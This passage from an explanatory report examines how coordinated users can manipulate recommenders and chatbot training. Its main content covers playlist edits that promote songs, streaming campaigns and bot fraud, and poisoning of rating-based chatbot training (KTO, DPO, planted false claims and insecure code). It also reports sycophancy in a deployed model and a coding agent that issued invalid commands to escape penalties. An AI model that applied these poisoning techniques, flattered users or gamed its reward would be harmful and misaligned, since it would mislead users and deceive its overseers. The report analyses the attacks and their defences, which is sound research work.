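Users then lose the benefit of each other's warnings. If 1,000 people report a fraudulent investment scheme, the next person should not have to discover the fraud alone. For reports of this kind, the company can have a moderator check the accusation instead of relying on the number of reports. A thousand reports might then get a post reviewed sooner, but the moderator would still decide whether the accusation was true.

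## Fans who reorder playlists to promote a song

Fans of a little-known musician can try to promote their songs on a streaming service by editing their playlists. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, by Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, describes an experiment that tested whether a few fans could get a new song recommended by adding it once to each of their playlists. The experiment used a recommender from Deezer that gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of the artists.

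### One new song per playlist

The recommender takes the opening songs of a playlist, in order, and picks others that are likely to follow. Deezer had used it for all its customers and released a public version. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained this version on the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, which contains playlists that American users created between 2010 and 2017, with an average of 66 songs each.

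The researchers treated each playlist as a separate user and picked between 10 and 20,000 of them at random to form the group. Every member inserted the same song, which appeared nowhere else in the data, and made no other changes. After training, they gave the model the first one to ten songs of 10,000 other playlists and counted how often it recommended the inserted song.

They measured the result as *amplification*, the gain in a target's recommendation rate divided by the share of the data changed to promote it:

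amplification = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

S(α) is now the fraction of test playlists for which the model recommends the song. S(0), the rate without a campaign, is zero for a new song. Suppose a group edits 250 of a million playlists, so α is 0.025%, and the model then recommends the song for 0.625% of the test playlists. The amplification is 0.625 / 0.025 = 25.

That was about the best result in the experiment. It means roughly 62 recommendations across the 10,000 test playlists, while an average song that appeared as often in the data got one or two. Groups with as few as 60 playlists also reached an amplification of up to 25, but for them this meant only about 15 recommendations.

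### Before a hit or after a rarity

The position of the song accounted for most of the difference. The model scores every song on how well it fits the opening, then recommends the K songs with the highest scores. A song ranked K + 1 isn't recommended, however close its score, so scattered support is wasted. Suppose a song has to follow a certain kind of opening ten times in the data to make the list for that opening. If 100 fans each insert it after a different kind of opening, it makes no lists, but if they agree on ten kinds, with ten fans for each, it makes all ten lists.

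Fans can concentrate their support by placing the new song directly before a hit. The members count the songs in their own playlists and insert the new song before the most common one. Members who don't have that hit use the next most common one, and so on. Playlist openings that lead to the same hit tend to be similar, so the model learns to recommend the new song where it would recommend the hit. In a check on the three most common hits, this placement got the new song into the top 50 for the targeted openings. When the researchers inserted it at random positions in the same playlists, it generally missed the top 50.

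The other method is to put the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half the songs in the dataset occur only once. When a member picks one of those, the new song follows its only occurrence in the data, which gives the group a local share of 100%.

Hardly any other listeners have the rare song, so it's less obvious why this should reach them. With 200 edited playlists, the model recommended the new song for about 46 of the 10,000 test playlists. If each of the 200 rare songs occurs in one playlist per million, only about two of the test playlists would contain one. The other recommendations must have come from playlists that the model treats as similar.

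### Large gains for small groups

The table shows the average amplification over five runs. The last column shows the results for rare songs as the fraction of test playlists that received the recommendation.

| Playlists edited | Fixed position | Random position | After a rare song | Test playlists reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0 to 0.02 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
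| 2,000 (0.2%) | 0 to 0.07 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Putting the song at the same position in every playlist had almost no effect at any of the five positions tested. Random positions helped larger groups on average, but the results varied too much between runs for a group to rely on them.

When the group uses rare songs, amplification falls as the group grows, probably because extra support doesn't help once the song is on a list. The song's total reach still increases. Placing the song before hits, by contrast, began to work only at about 1,000 playlists, since smaller groups couldn't compete with the songs that already precede those hits. Amplification then rose, at a slowing rate, to about 10 with 20,000 playlists, where the model recommended the song for about a fifth of the test playlists. A typical song that occurs equally often has an amplification of 1.8.

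The effect also depended on the amount of training. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner normally trained the model for 18 passes over the data. For a group of 1,000 using rare songs, the amplification was 0.02 after one pass and 8 after two. As with the dash in the résumés, the network needs repeated exposure to learn the pattern, so a service that trains on each playlist only once might be harder to influence.

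Members can find the hits by pooling their own playlists, but to find the rarest songs they need to know how common each song is on the whole service. A group that had 1% of the playlists and could see another 1% of the data achieved about 30% of the amplification possible with perfect counts. With 10% of the data, it achieved more than half.

Public stream counts worked better. The researchers collected the counts that Spotify displays in its browser version and used them to guess which songs were rare in the playlists. The same group then achieved over 85% of the full amplification, even though the counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2017 or earlier. A group with 0.1% of the playlists achieved about half, which would reduce its amplification from 16 to about 8.

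### The cost to everyone else

The model recommends a fixed number of songs, so every place the new song gains is one another song loses. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that these losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity, with no sign that any particular artist suffered. The hits the group had used as markers kept their recommendations.

This suggests that one campaign does little harm, but a thousand could do much more. If each list has 50 places and a promoted song appears on 0.5% of lists, it takes 0.01% of all places. A thousand such songs would take 10%. Stars could also use the method, and their larger fan clubs would reach far more listeners, even at a lower amplification. One person who owned thousands of playlists could use it too.

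The model's accuracy barely changed. For large groups, the loss was consistent with fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displacing something the listener wanted. Recommendations to the group's members didn't get noticeably worse either. A streaming company that monitors only overall accuracy would therefore have little reason to suspect a campaign.

Checking individual accounts wouldn't help much, because each member is a real customer with a real listening history who has added one song to a playlist of 66. Even sixty people adding the same unknown song in one week might be friends of a local band.

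A company that knows the strategy can spot it more easily by comparing playlists. A song inserted at a random point in a 66-song playlist lands directly after the rarest song about once in 66 times. If it does so in all 60 playlists, that can't be a coincidence. Fans could disguise the pattern by placing some copies elsewhere, but this would weaken the effect. A minimum number of appearances, like ByteDance's, would stop a group of 60 if set at 100, but it would also hold back honest newcomers. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner left testing defences to future work.

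The researchers tested the strategy only in an offline simulation on old playlists, whereas a streaming service today can also learn from what people play, skip and search for. Real fans would be less varied than a random sample of users, so their playlists might mostly influence recommendations to people who already like similar music. The researchers illustrate the possible benefit with an artist whose income rises from $40 to $1,000, but this assumes that plays increase 25-fold along with recommendations, and listeners can ignore a recommendation.

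### Fake customers and a limit on the damage

Researchers studied shilling attacks, a cruder version of this tactic, long before they studied fans. These attacks usually rely on fake accounts that give the seller's product top ratings but rate other products much as real customers do, so that the recommender treats the accounts as people with similar tastes. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2018) mentions an incident in which somebody got Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people who had looked at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

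Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users liked. The simplest method, nearest neighbours, finds the past users whose ratings best match the customer's and averages their opinions of the next product. Attackers can exploit this by copying real profiles and adding false ratings for products the real users had not rated.

Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which half of all profiles are copies of this kind. Every honest user likes a certain product, so the prediction should be 1, but the fakes lower it to 2/3. The same happens with every second product, however many ratings the customer supplies, because each honest neighbour has a fake copy that matches the customer equally well.

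They prove that another class of algorithms, which they call linear, recovers from such errors. A linear algorithm's forecast is a mixture of the forecasts it would make from honest profiles alone and from fake profiles alone. This works without identifying the fake profiles, because each new rating from the customer shifts weight towards whichever forecast fitted that rating better. If 10% of profiles are fake, the weights start at 9 to 1 in favour of the honest forecast. If each rating is twice as likely under the honest forecast as under the fake one, five ratings raise the ratio to 288 to 1.

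The proof limits the distortion averaged over a customer's first n predictions:

distortion ≤ √( ln(1 / (1 − α)) / (2n) )

Here α is the share of profiles that manipulators control. The distortion is the typical change in a prediction (the root mean square), with ratings scaled from 0 to 1. The formula holds because the honest forecast always starts with a weight of 1 − α, which caps the total damage over all predictions. The more predictions there are, the less damage this cap allows per prediction on average.

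If manipulators own 10% of the profiles, the limit is about 0.05 once a customer has rated 21 products, so a system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without manipulation would still be right at least 75% of the time. If they owned half the profiles, the customer would need to rate 139 products to reach the same limit. The guarantee holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know every honest rating, so it covers real people as well as fake accounts.

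Yan and Van Roy tested this on 4,000 Netflix users' ratings of 500 films. They added as many as 4,000 fake profiles, which promoted half the films. Distortion stayed within the limit for a linear algorithm and for one that behaves almost linearly when it has enough data, but it was far above the limit for a nearest-neighbour algorithm. All three were less accurate than Netflix's own system, but the researchers hadn't tuned them to match it.

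A limit on average distortion does little to hinder fans who are promoting one song. Yan and Van Roy warn that they offer no guarantee for any particular product, and a group can concentrate all the distortion the limit allows on one product. A group with 10% of the profiles could shift the prediction for a single film by up to 0.23, or almost one star on a five-star scale.

A group with 0.01% of the profiles could shift a prediction by at most 0.007. That would hardly matter for a film rating, but a new song starts with almost no chance of being the listener's next choice, so a tiny increase might lift it into the top K. The proof of this limit is therefore more useful to a service that displays predicted ratings than to one that shows a short list of songs.

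### Readers who boost books for other people

Fans promote music they like, whereas the users in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* boost niche items for other people's benefit. That study surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided something to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors.

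The study explains when this can work. Its model recommender summarises everyone's ratings as a set of patterns and drops the weakest ones. If 100 people like one niche book and nothing else, and each gives it a rating of 1, their pattern has a strength of √100 = 10. If the recommender drops everything below 20, it loses track of their taste and offers them bestsellers. Now suppose 1,000 readers of bestsellers each give the niche book 0.6. The strength becomes

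√(100 + 1,000 · 0.6²) = 21.4

and the pattern survives. The full condition also deducts an allowance for the helpers' own tastes, so a real group would need more people. The helpers also have to rate the niche book below their own favourites, or the recommender may start offering it to them instead.

Ekaterina Fedorova and her colleagues, who wrote the study, tested a looser version on Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to choose two of four young-adult books for each reader. Then they changed the data so that 80% of the people who read the most popular books each added a book by one of ten neglected authors. Before the change, the model recommended Matthew Crow's book to 7% of the test readers who had put it on their shelves. Afterwards it recommended the book to all of them, and the figure was at least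 90% for each of the ten authors.

These results are less impressive than they look. Each author had only 10 to 26 such readers in the test, and far fewer than 80% of readers would join a real campaign. The changed data also made the ten books popular. A model that had merely learned to recommend them to everybody would have scored 100% with the readers who wanted them. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%, but that test used mostly other books, so this problem would barely have affected the result.

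### Streaming campaigns and filtered plays

Fans of the Korean group BTS already run organised campaigns, mainly to raise chart positions by playing songs over and over. US BTS ARMY's *Streaming Guide* advises fans to "act like a human, not a robot" by playing three or four other songs between repeats instead of looping one, and by occasionally liking or skipping a song.

These rules are a response to filtering. Spotify's *Artificial Streaming* defines an artificial stream as one that "doesn't reflect genuine user listening intent", including any play by a bot. When Spotify detects such streams, it pays no royalties on them, leaves them out of its public counts and charts, and doesn't let them improve the song's recommendations. It can also remove the song from Spotify's playlists.

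A filter can weaken a campaign without catching anyone, because fans play the promoted song less often to avoid it. A fan who looped a three-minute song for 24 hours would play it 480 times, but only 120 times with three other songs of the same length between repeats. Some groups accept a higher risk of being filtered. In a sample playlist from ARMY on Amazon Music, the promoted song takes up four of the eight places, and the group recommends changing playlists every seven to eight hours. BTS Playlists' *BTS Streaming Playlists* uses short songs by other artists as fillers to avoid filtering while leaving as much time as possible for BTS.

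These fans also arrange playlists, but they choose the order to get plays past a filter rather than to teach a model which song comes next. Repeating a song would be useless in the Deezer experiment, where a playlist is a list of different songs.

Devoted fans are a difficult case for Spotify because it can't observe intent. Somebody who plays BTS's "Butter" in the background all day is a real customer and may enjoy the song, but may be playing it mainly for the charts. K-Soul (2021) reported in *BTS fans trend #InvestigateSpotify* that fans protested under that hashtag in May 2021 after finding that many of their plays of the song hadn't counted. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of those plays were excessive rather than ordinary listening. IMPALA's *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members*, written for independent record companies, cautions that no single indicator is enough to confirm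 manipulation.

Charts can limit how much one fan's plays count without judging the fan's motives. According to the fan site BTS ARMY Streamer, Australia's chart counts only a listener's first ten plays of a song. Playing it 120 times would then have no more effect than playing it ten times, but a campaign could still gain influence by recruiting more people.

Billboard, which compiles the main American charts, gives paid plays more weight. Baller Alert's *Drake Slams Billboard's 2027 Streaming Rules* explains that an album currently earns one unit on the album chart for every 1,000 plays by paying subscribers or 2,500 plays by free users. From January 2027, 1,500 free plays will be enough, so a free play will count for two-thirds as much as a paid one, up from 40%. Billboard bases the ratio on streaming revenue, but the ratio also affects how useful free accounts are to a manipulator. US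 BTS ARMY suggests that fans consider subscribing because paid plays count for more.

Bots remain a problem for all these methods. In summer 2026, Malcolm Todd's 2024 song "Earrings" jumped to the top of Spotify's daily American chart. Spotify later removed more than half a million plays, according to *Spotify's streaming fraud issue runs so deep that Kalshi traders are profiting* (Mangalam, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Spotify blamed bots for a large share of the disputed plays and that nothing suggested Todd was involved. The likely motive was a bet on Kalshi, a prediction market, where people had wagered about $3 million on the most-streamed song of June. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* adds that a Kalshi trader reportedly alerted Spotify, and that Kalshi paid out before Spotify corrected the count.

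The US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into streaming fraud that October, and Baller Alert reports that the office identified manipulated playlists as one of the tactics, alongside bots and click farms. The edits in the Deezer experiment would be harder to find than the bots were. Sixty fans who each add one song to a playlist cause no jump in plays, and the automatic penalties that Spotify describes apply to streams, not to playlist edits.

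## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbots

Unlike fans who can add any song they like to a playlist, people who rate a chatbot can't write its answers. A group that wants to teach it a false claim therefore has to get the model to produce the claim first, which is easy. Making the claim appear when other people ask ordinary questions is harder, and depends on how the company trains on ratings.

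### From a click to the weights

In Meta's experiment with hearts, a separate model learned to predict the reactions, and its predictions then served as a reward. A company can also skip that step and train the chatbot directly on the ratings. Two common methods for this compare the model with a frozen copy from before the training, called the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, they calculate how much more likely the answer has become:

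r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer to this prompt, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. At the start of training, r is zero.

*Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, or KTO, works with single ratings such as a thumbs-up. For each one, it adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z₀) )

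f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the loss responds to r, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference on this prompt overall. Suppose β is 0.1 and z₀ is zero. If training doubles the probability of an answer that got a thumbs-up, r rises to 0.69 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.483. If the answer got a thumbs-down, the same change raises the loss to 0.517, so training pushes the probability down instead.

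*Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, needs two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the user preferred:

loss = −log σ( β · (r_w − r_l) )

r_w belongs to the preferred answer and r_l to the rejected one. Only the difference between them counts. If the preferred answer falls from 1% to 0.5% while the rejected one falls from 50% to 5%, the difference rises from 0 to 1.61. The loss goes down even though the model now gives the preferred answer half as often.

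### Ratings for an animal that doesn't exist

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who controls only prompts and ratings can plant a false claim in a model. One of the false claims was about an invented African animal called a wag. The simulated attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and the false one, then gave the false statement a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down.

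The random choice is needed because users can't rate an answer that never appears, and training can't make an answer more likely if the model already gives it every time. Models mostly complied with the request to choose at random. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 68% for Zephyr, two open models with 7 billion weights each.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted and the rest from a public collection. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the wag, without the attacker's instructions. It chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added an ordinary question about the wag to each prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack without the added question removed the model's preference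 for the true statement, and the attack with it created a moderate preference for the false one.

The attack was even more effective with false financial news. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. The 34% starting figure is high, which means the model was already unsure about such questions. The model's general knowledge hardly changed in these tests, so an operator who checked only standard benchmark scores would have seen little sign of the attack.

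| Planted content | Planted ratings | Type of question | False or insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 51% to 65% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 of 10,100 | Choice of two | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 60% |
| Invented animal or false news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open | No effect |
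| Highest volume tested | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open | 16% |

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements, so open questions are a more realistic test. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model answered as it had before the attack, even when planted ratings made up 40% of a set of 5,000. They had to plant half of a set of 10,000 ratings to get false content into 16% of open answers.

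The limits of the interface explain much of this failure. In a separate test, the researchers edited the dataset themselves, pairing ordinary questions about the wag with false answers. With the same proportion of planted examples, the model then made the false claim in 93% of open answers. Users can't create such records, because the model doesn't make the claim until they put it in the prompt. Their ratings mostly taught the model what to say after that unusual prompt and had little effect on its answers to plain questions.

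Code was the exception. The attacker gave thumbs-up ratings to programs that contact a website without checking its security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. After 200 planted ratings, 60% of the model's solutions to open coding tasks had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code and only had to learn to do so more often, whereas it had to learn the wag from scratch. If they are right, coding assistants are easier to corrupt through ratings than general chatbots.

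### Poisoned pairs

The attack was much weaker with DPO. With the same 200 planted examples in 2,000, Hillel and colleagues report 11% on forced choices and 5% on open questions. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either way it is far below the 65% for KTO. They still call the effects comparable and conclude that the weakness isn't specific to one training method. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that DPO doesn't remove the weakness completely.

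*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between learning a preference and acting on it. The attacker poisoned 10% of the pairs to make models speak negatively about AI. After DPO, the models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but their own answers to new prompts only partly reflected that preference. One possible reason, as in the example above, is that DPO can widen the gap between two answers without making the planted one common.

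Attackers who can write the pairs themselves have done much better. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the pairs used to train a small model that answers questions about images. On two of the three tasks, the effect was strong by the second pass over the data and persisted through three more passes.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked chatbot training that uses a separate reward model. They wanted the chatbot to mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a good or bad light, so they added pairs of answers to the training data in which an answer of this kind was marked as the better one. With 2,000 added pairs, or 4.6% of one dataset, the reward model favoured these answers 88% of the time, up from 22%, when comparing them with the ones people had originally chosen. In a larger dataset, 3,500 pairs, or 1%, raised the figure from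 65% to 90%. One round of training the chatbot with the poisoned reward model then doubled the rate of such mentions in most experiments.

These attackers added text of their own, which users can't do by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. However, the larger dataset took its preferences from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. Organised votes there could therefore end up in a chatbot's preference data even if the voters never used the chatbot.

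### A hundred clicks

In the false-news test, the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues think this is because planted ratings all push the weights in the same direction, while ratings of recipes or poems don't affect a claim about the stock market. They also cite a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, which found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples, however large the dataset is.

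Local share gives the same result. If none of the 10,000 clean ratings concern the false headline, the group's 100 ratings make up 1% of the data but all of the ratings on that subject. Adding another million ratings on other subjects would lower only the first figure. Clean ratings on the same subject would counteract the group's.

If a company trains on a random sample of its ratings, the number of planted ratings an attack needs grows with the total number the company receives. Suppose it receives 50 million ratings and keeps one million at random. A group that wants 100 planted ratings in the sample then has to submit about 5,000. Larger training batches can also dilute planted ratings, because each update to the model is based on an average over a batch. Hillel and colleagues used batches of 33. In a batch of 3,300, a single planted rating would count for a hundredth as much in that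 average, though larger training steps could offset this.

Hillel and colleagues emphasise the threat of one person submitting all 100 ratings, but 100 people could also submit one each. Because the attack uses both thumbs-up and thumbs-down, every rating would contribute to it. No individual account would look unusual, but the conversations would stand out because 100 strangers would all have asked for a random choice involving the same odd claim.

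### What a small model can show

Commercial chatbots are much larger than the 7-billion-weight models in these tests, and their makers may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't examine. The GPT-5 result shows only that a leading model will produce the responses that attackers would rate up. Only OpenAI could test whether those ratings would change the model.

Larger models may be more resistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in the text from which models first learn language, then tuned those models to follow instructions. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the planted bias after tuning, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. But this result only covers an attack made before tuning. A larger model might learn planted data faster when they are part of the tuning itself.

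The experiments on small models show that the mechanism works. An operator can no longer safely assume that ratings affect only tone and style, or that a preference learned from a contrived prompt stays with that prompt. The experiments can't show how many clicks it would take to manipulate a commercial chatbot.

### The flattering update

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update because the updated model flattered users. This is the best-known case of ordinary ratings affecting a deployed model. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

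OpenAI believes that the new reward based on users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the company's automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the model on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the sycophancy was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the old model the next day.

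The live trial couldn't have caught the problem, because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. A coordinated campaign could exploit the same overlap, as it could with Meta's hearts.

The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI thinks each change may have played a part. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could also help against organised raters, who would have to keep pretending for longer.

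Meta's experiment with hearts is clearer evidence, because the three versions differed only in how much weight they gave hearts. Han and colleagues found that users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training reinforced the word, which appeared in 0.72% of the ordinary model's messages and 2.8% of those from the version that gave hearts the most weight. That version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

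An organised group would need roughly 720 extra hearts in the training set to create an equally strong link for a word as common as "bye", and fewer for a rarer one. If "bye" was as common in the original traffic as in the ordinary model's messages, about 720 of the 100,000 training messages with hearts would have contained it by chance, and the doubled rate makes that 1,440. Whether the model would then overuse the word is less certain, since the helpfulness and safety rewards might oppose it.

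Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could encounter the flattery, and OpenAI acted within days. A planted claim about one company would appear only when somebody asked about that company, so it could stay in a model much longer.

### Products that learn from ratings and edits

Several companies have described how they train on their users' reactions. Votes on public leaderboards are different because they affect a model's reputation more directly than its weights.

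| Product | User actions | New versions | Disclosed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Five major updates in GPT-4o's first year | Safety tests, expert testing, live trials |
| Meta's AI characters | Thumbs-up, continuing the chat | 15 in about 20 months | Safety and privacy filter, removal of near-duplicates, limit per character |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting suggested code | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |
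| Cursor Composer | Reactions to the agent's work | As often as every five hours | Tests for regressions |
| GitHub Copilot | Accepted or edited code, thumbs ratings | Not stated | Business accounts excluded |

Most of these checks are meant to detect whether a model has got worse or whether content is unsuitable, and none is meant specifically to find organised users. Companies may also use secret filters, as reCAPTCHA's operators did.

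Meta's rules for choosing its character chatbots' training data come closest to a defence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes these chatbots, which are on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and have personalities that users can design. Meta removes prompts that are very similar to each other and allows no single character to supply more than 3% of the conversations in the training data. These rules are there to keep the data varied, but they would also hinder 100 people who all sent the same prompt. The group could instead mix several versions of the prompt, which made the attack slightly more effective on open questions in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. However, prompts about the same claim might still be similar enough for Meta's method to remove.

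Meta also found that user signals were noisy even after extensive filtering. It therefore relies mainly on the preferences of trained annotators and uses predicted thumbs-up ratings and continued chats to help select training examples.

Code editors react much faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor's autocomplete learns when to make a suggestion. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward is

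0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 25%. Suppose ordinary users accept a certain insecure shortcut 20% of the time, so the model learns not to show it. If a group that always accepts it makes up more than 6.25% of the people who see it, the overall rate passes 25% and the model learns to show it to everyone. A group trying to suppress a suggestion that others accept 30% of the time would need almost 17%. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion, among other things.

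The group is also limited to accepting what the model shows. Once the model has stopped suggesting the shortcut, members have few chances to bring it back. They could write the surrounding code so that the shortcut is the obvious next step, much as the wag's promoters did with their prompts.

GitHub has also used data from Copilot's free and individual paid plans since 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data include ratings and the suggestions that people accept or change. GitHub leaves out business customers, which protects their code but also removes many programmers whose ordinary choices would have diluted a coordinated campaign.

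Opting out of training later may not undo a group's influence on a chatbot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that turning off ChatGPT's training setting doesn't remove earlier eligible conversations. Contractors who review real chats might notice a strange prompt, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the chats.

### Caps and filters

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can submit. If the limit is five, one person needs 20 accounts to submit 100 ratings. This works only if accounts are hard to obtain, and it does not stop 100 people from submitting one rating each.

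An operator could also ignore ratings of answers that the user dictated. If a reply mostly repeats a sentence from the prompt, a thumbs-up is weak evidence of the quality of the model's own work. This rule would catch the wag prompts, but it would also discard some honest ratings, such as those for proofreading. It would be less effective for code, where a prompt can request an insecure setting without containing the finished program.

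Discarding bad records can teach a model to produce more of them. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, issues commands such as "read this file", and the company at first threw out training examples that contained an invalid command. Jackson and colleagues found that the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. An operator that drops suspicious ratings needs to check what the model can gain by making its answers look suspicious.

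Planted preferences are hard to detect from their content. Baumgärtner and colleagues found such detection ineffective against their pairs, which closely resembled the originals. Training the reward model and the chatbot on different data helped more. The reward model may then learn to score praise of Coca-Cola highly, but the chatbot hasn't learned to write such praise, so it produces fewer examples to be rewarded.

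Vetted annotators offer more protection, since their preferences are *trusted data*, examples from sources the operator has checked. Han and colleagues suggest using the heart score only for answers that already score well for helpfulness. Even a thousand hearts could then not make up for a very low score from the annotators' model. This works for repeated goodbyes, but a model that lacks the relevant facts may rate a false claim about an obscure company as helpful.

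Checking the facts would close that gap. *VEPA* (2026) applies this idea to safety filters for AI agents, which learn new rules from feedback but apply a rule only once there is verified evidence for it. In a test that corrupted 10% of the feedback on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the results suggest that the evidence requirement limited the damage. A chatbot company could similarly check a highly rated factual claim before training on it, but this wouldn't work for matters of taste, such as whether a joke is funny.

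*Robust preference tuning* is meant to limit the effect of false ratings without identifying them. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues, for example, assume in a 2024 paper that an attacker has manipulated up to a given fraction of the data, including the answers and the feedback. Other methods deal only with reversed preferences. If 900 people prefer one answer and 100 planted ratings favour another, a method that allows for 10% false ratings can still recover the right preference. It cannot do so if only the attackers have rated the subject, because there are no honest ratings to use. Robust learning from demonstrations has the same problem.

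### What strategyproof ratings give up

A company could instead try to remove the incentive to rate dishonestly. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that several existing methods are not strategyproof. In one of them, a single person who disagrees with everybody else can gain influence by pretending to care intensely about something that matters to no one. In the worst case, this makes the trained model almost useless to the group as a whole.

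A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, but this protection can leave raters much less satisfied overall. With k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best model would give them. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one rater out of 100 and the other 99 want the opposite, it satisfies only 1% of the raters.

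Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by adding assumptions, including that the company can adjust each feature of an answer, such as brevity or warmth, independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for each feature instead of the average, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the model with the best worst-case result. When the estimates are exact, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Raters then gain nothing by exaggerating, because a vote counts the same however strongly the rater feels.

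Strong feelings therefore count for too little. If 51 people slightly like emojis and 49 can't stand them, the model keeps using emojis. The method's guarantee of a nearly optimal model relies on the median being close to the average when there are many raters, which isn't true when opinions are this lopsided.

The method also needs a great deal of data from each person. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the loss in average satisfaction is at most about

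√(d / k) + k · √(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. With 10 features and 1,000 raters, the first term is 0.1. Getting the second term down to 0.1 as well would take a billion comparisons from each rater. This is only an upper bound, so the method may work with far fewer, but most chatbot users rate a handful of answers at most. The theory also has the company choose the questions, whereas users write their own prompts.

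The guarantee covers only people who act alone, which is the more serious gap when groups coordinate. Suppose Ana loves emojis and mildly dislikes jokes, Ben loves jokes and mildly dislikes emojis, and Carla dislikes both. If they vote honestly, emojis and jokes both lose by two to one. Neither Ana nor Ben can improve the result by lying alone. But if each agrees to vote for the other's favourite as well as their own, both features win by two to one. Ana and Ben are happier with this result, while Carla gets two features she dislikes.

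## Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena and review bombs on Steam

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, uses its visitors' votes to rank chatbots from competing companies. The ranking is public, unlike the thumbs-up ratings that chatbot companies usually keep to themselves, and a high place is valuable advertising. The site opened in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* later reported more than three million votes in total.

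### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

Arena gives each model a rating R and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other. This is the Bradley-Terry formula:

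P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a) / 400))

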